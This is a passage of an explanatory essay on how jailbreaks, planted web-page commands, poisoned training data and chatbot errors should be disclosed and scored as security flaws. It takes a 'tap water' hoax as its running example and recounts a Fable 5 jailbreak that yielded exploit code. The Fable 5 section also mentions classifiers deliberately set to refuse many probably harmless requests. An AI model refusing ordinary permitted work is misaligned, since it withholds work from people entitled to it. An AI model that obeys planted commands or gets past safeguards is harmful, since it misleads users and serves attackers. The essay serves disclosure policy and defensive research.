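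Companies often promise not to pursue researchers who follow their security rules (a "safe harbour"). Jailbreak researchers often lack this protection, since the promise may not apply if the security programme excludes jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that testing a chatbot for harmful output breaks its usage policy. A researcher who wants to warn a company may therefore have to admit to breaking its rules without knowing how it will respond.

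Barton-Cooper encountered the lack of a reporting channel in October 2025, when he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. His email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering, because a record of the warning could help someone prove negligence.

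OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks involving weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. They want the agreements to keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms once the weakness is fixed or a set period has passed. They also propose an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports directly to the CERT Coordination Center.

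Both authors work in this field, and Gleave's organisation tests models for their developers. They therefore want to change the system they describe for the sake of their own work as well as for the public, but their examples still show a real gap.

A company can give researchers rights to report and publish jailbreaks without calling every jailbreak a vulnerability. Anthropic's reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 accepts submissions from anyone, without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic gave them these rights without assigning a CVE identifier. A company could do the same for planted pages or false medical answers, but it has less reason to if it regards them as routine content complaints.

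### A wider category of flaw

Cattell and colleagues propose a category, the "flaw", that does not depend on confidentiality, integrity or availability. They define it as any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Intent covers what the model is for and whom it serves, and scope covers what it should and shouldn't do. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues argued for a similar category, with its own disclosure process.

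In Cattell and colleagues' version, a developer would describe a model's intent and scope in an extended form of the model card, the document that accompanies many published models. An automated system would help check whether a reported problem recurs, and an independent panel would settle disputes. If many people began using the model for something its developer hadn't foreseen, the scope could grow to include that use.

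Suppose a developer states that its assistant should answer questions about public health from reliable sources and ignore commands in web pages. If a planted command then changes the assistant's answer about tap water, that is a flaw, whether or not anyone accepts that it violates integrity. It is also a flaw if a poisoned model makes the same false claim. A researcher could report either one without first settling the definition of a vulnerability.

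The definition also gives the developer a lot of control. A company that wanted few reports could write a narrow scope, or state that its chatbot is not a source of facts. The panel and the growing scope should limit this, but only if the company accepts the panel's decisions. The word "unexpected" is also a problem, since every developer expects a chatbot to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues would judge mistakes together, on a fair sample, but they also recognise that some failures are unacceptable even once, so someone has to decide whether a false warning about tap water is one of them.

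Reports about language models are harder to check than reports about ordinary software. A company may change a hosted model without users noticing, and once it fixes a problem, nobody outside the company can reproduce it. Ethical complaints are also hard to assess because a report that a model is biased may itself be biased. A wider category lets people bring such disputes to the panel, but the panel still has to resolve them.

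### The Fable 5 episode

A reported jailbreak disrupted a major product in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the US government placed both models under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to a technology. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

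The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the prompt was reportedly just "fix this code".

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocked because the company had deliberately set its classifiers to refuse many probably harmless requests.

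The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

This account comes from Anthropic, whose products the government had restricted, so it is not neutral about how serious the jailbreak was. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, but admitted that it knew little about the specifics. The government and Anthropic had no shared scale for comparing their judgements, and Anthropic proposed one on the day the controls ended.

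### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic's proposal, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different harmful tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
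- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Anthropic later turned these into a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor adds the four scores to find the level, and may then raise that level but not lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy or widespread it is.

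The score depends on when someone uses the jailbreak. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, and no other tool could have, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same output would score zero. By this reasoning, the Amazon technique would probably have scored at or near zero, if Anthropic's tests were sound.

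In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group Anthropic helped found, published a similar framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the framework scores four criteria from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope determine severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery determine likelihood. The Forum treats capability gain as the most important criterion and lets it limit the effect of the others. It invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

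Resilient Cyber objects that these scores leave out what the model can do in a particular product. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The article also questions whether the companies that make the models should own the scale. Its author would prefer a body such as OWASP, and is a founding member of OWASP's project to develop a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

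### Why a disinformation jailbreak may score low

Both frameworks cover only cybersecurity, and Anthropic explicitly excludes fraud and scams that involve no hacking. Applying their criteria to the tap water hoax is therefore a thought experiment, but it shows what the criteria would miss if someone extended them beyond cybersecurity. Suppose the jailbreak is public, works with a single message and can produce false notices on almost any subject.

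| Criterion | The tap water hoax | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user could write the notice by hand or ask another model | Zero |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many false claims | High |
| Ease of weaponization | One message produces text that is ready to post | High |
| Discoverability | Anyone can look it up | High |

Under Anthropic's rule, the zero in the first row ends the scoring, and the jailbreak is classed as informational. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scored zero may still be harmful and that companies should deal with it through their usual policies. For disinformation, those are probably their policies on content issues.

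A different formula can give almost the opposite result. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a jailbreak as

10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × fidelity of the output)

If the hoax jailbreak works on four of five vendors' products, eight of ten models and every subject tested, with a fidelity of 90%, it scores 10 × (0.2 + 0.12 + 0.3 + 0.27), or 8.9 out of 10. The formula measures how widely and how well a jailbreak works, but not what the attacker could have done without it.

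The score of zero seems right for a single notice, because the jailbreak adds almost nothing to the harm the user could already do. It is less convincing for an operation that needs thousands of personal conversations, where the model replaces labour rather than expertise. An assessor who asked only whether the output was better than an expert's could miss the labour saved.

Capability gain is also a poor criterion for judging planted pages. A stranger who puts a false claim on an unknown website could have written it without the chatbot. The chatbot gives them an audience of people who asked about the subject and trust the answer. Barlow instead proposes rating safety problems by their outcome, including who sees the output and how much harm it could do. A false answer from the water company's own assistant would then rate as more serious than the same answer in an internal test. But in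 her model, each client defines its own worst case, so harm to residents might count only as far as it damages the company's finances or reputation.

### What the proof about guardrails establishes

Some people argue that jailbreaks can't be vulnerabilities because nobody will ever eliminate them. They can now cite *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), a peer-reviewed article by a NIST scientist who also led the institute's classification of attacks. According to Help Net Security's summary, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), the article shows that every finite set of guardrails has at least one prompt that can get past it.

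The proof extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which showed that a consistent system of rules that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In an earlier version of the article, Vassilev starts from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's later form of the result, which is roughly that a system with a limited amount of information in its rules can't prove everything that is true about more complex objects. Vassilev adapts this to guardrails that must enforce a policy against harmful behaviour, and concludes that no set of guardrails is robust.

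This is a claim that a successful prompt exists, not a measure of how long an attacker would need to find one or how often an ordinary user would enter one by accident. In FAR.AI's results, one model cost $58 to break, while another withstood a search costing $14,200. If every product has some successful prompt, the proof applies equally to both.

The claim also can't apply to a chatbot that refuses every request, since no prompt would get anything harmful out of it. It can apply only to products that must also answer legitimate questions. Real chatbots accept messages of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. In principle a finite table could list the forbidden ones, but nobody could ever build it, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible messages of 100 tokens. For actual products, this number may be a more direct obstacle than incompleteness.

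Developers can still fix a particular jailbreak. Anthropic blocked the Amazon technique almost completely within weeks. But the improved set of guardrails is still finite, so the proof implies that some other prompt will defeat it. NIST therefore concludes that conventional security models can't make AI completely unassailable, and presents the result as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

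Developers don't expect to remove every vulnerability from a web browser either, but they still number and repair the ones they find. The proof therefore doesn't show that jailbreaks fall outside security. It does suggest that guardrails resemble virus scanners, which always miss something. Under the CVE Program's rules, a missed detection by such a product generally isn't a vulnerability.

The result is less relevant to false claims. When a chatbot repeats a plain falsehood from a fetched page, nobody has used a prompt to defeat a guardrail. Better guardrails might block the claim, but only if they had a way to determine that it was false.

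### The tap water cases on five tests

The arguments depend on five properties: whether the attack harms someone other than the attacker, whether the attacker crossed a boundary, whether an agreed specification shows that the output is wrong, whether others can reproduce the problem, and whether a fix exists. The planted page has two rows in the table because a page containing a command gives different results from one containing a plain claim.

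| Case | Separate victim | Boundary crossed | Agreed specification | Reproducible | Available fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Only once the user posts the hoax | The developer's restriction | Partly, in the developer's rules | Yes, as a success rate | For a known technique, but not for all |
| Planted page with a command | Yes | Yes, a stranger instructs the model | Yes, pages have no authority | Yes, as a success rate | Partial |
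| Planted page with only a claim | Yes | No, if it is the stranger's own site | Only if the truth is established | While the system still fetches the page | Block or demote the page |
| Poisoned training data | Yes | Yes, if someone altered data or a model without permission | For a backdoor; a false claim needs a reference | Yes, with access to the weights | Withdraw or retrain the model |
| Plain error | Yes | No | Only if the truth is established | Sometimes | Often no specific one |

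The tests aren't equally important. A flaw in an old router remains a vulnerability even if its maker has gone out of business and nobody will repair it. The lack of a fix makes a report less useful, but it doesn't change what the attacker did. A separate victim isn't enough to make something a vulnerability, since a resident who receives an ordinary error is also a victim.

By these criteria, the planted command has the best claim to be a vulnerability. It harms someone who did nothing wrong, it gives a stranger control that the product's rules don't allow, and a tester can demonstrate this without deciding what is true about the water. The fix is incomplete, but some products resisted such commands far better than others in Gray Swan's tests. A company could reasonably rate a false answer as less severe than a stolen file and still accept both as security reports.

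A poisoned model also counts as a vulnerability if somebody tampered with its training data or weights. The case is clearest for an altered file that people can identify and withdraw. The case is weaker if the attacker only published false articles on their own website and the developer chose to collect them. That attacker crossed no more of a boundary than the author of a planted page, although the falsehood is harder to remove.

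The planted claim is better treated like search spam. Someone has attacked the resident, but the useful response is to demote the page, check for related sites and correct the answer. Abuse teams already do this kind of work. If they have no way to receive reports from outside researchers, a flaw disclosure process could provide one, and nobody would first have to decide whether the claim breached integrity.

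The jailbreak is a security matter when the refusal withholds an ability that attackers can't easily get elsewhere. The water hoax does not meet that condition, so treating it as a content issue is reasonable, as long as the person who reports it is safe from legal action. The plain error involves no attacker. A resident who receives it needs a quick correction, and the developer needs to know how often such errors happen, but a vulnerability identifier helps neither of them.
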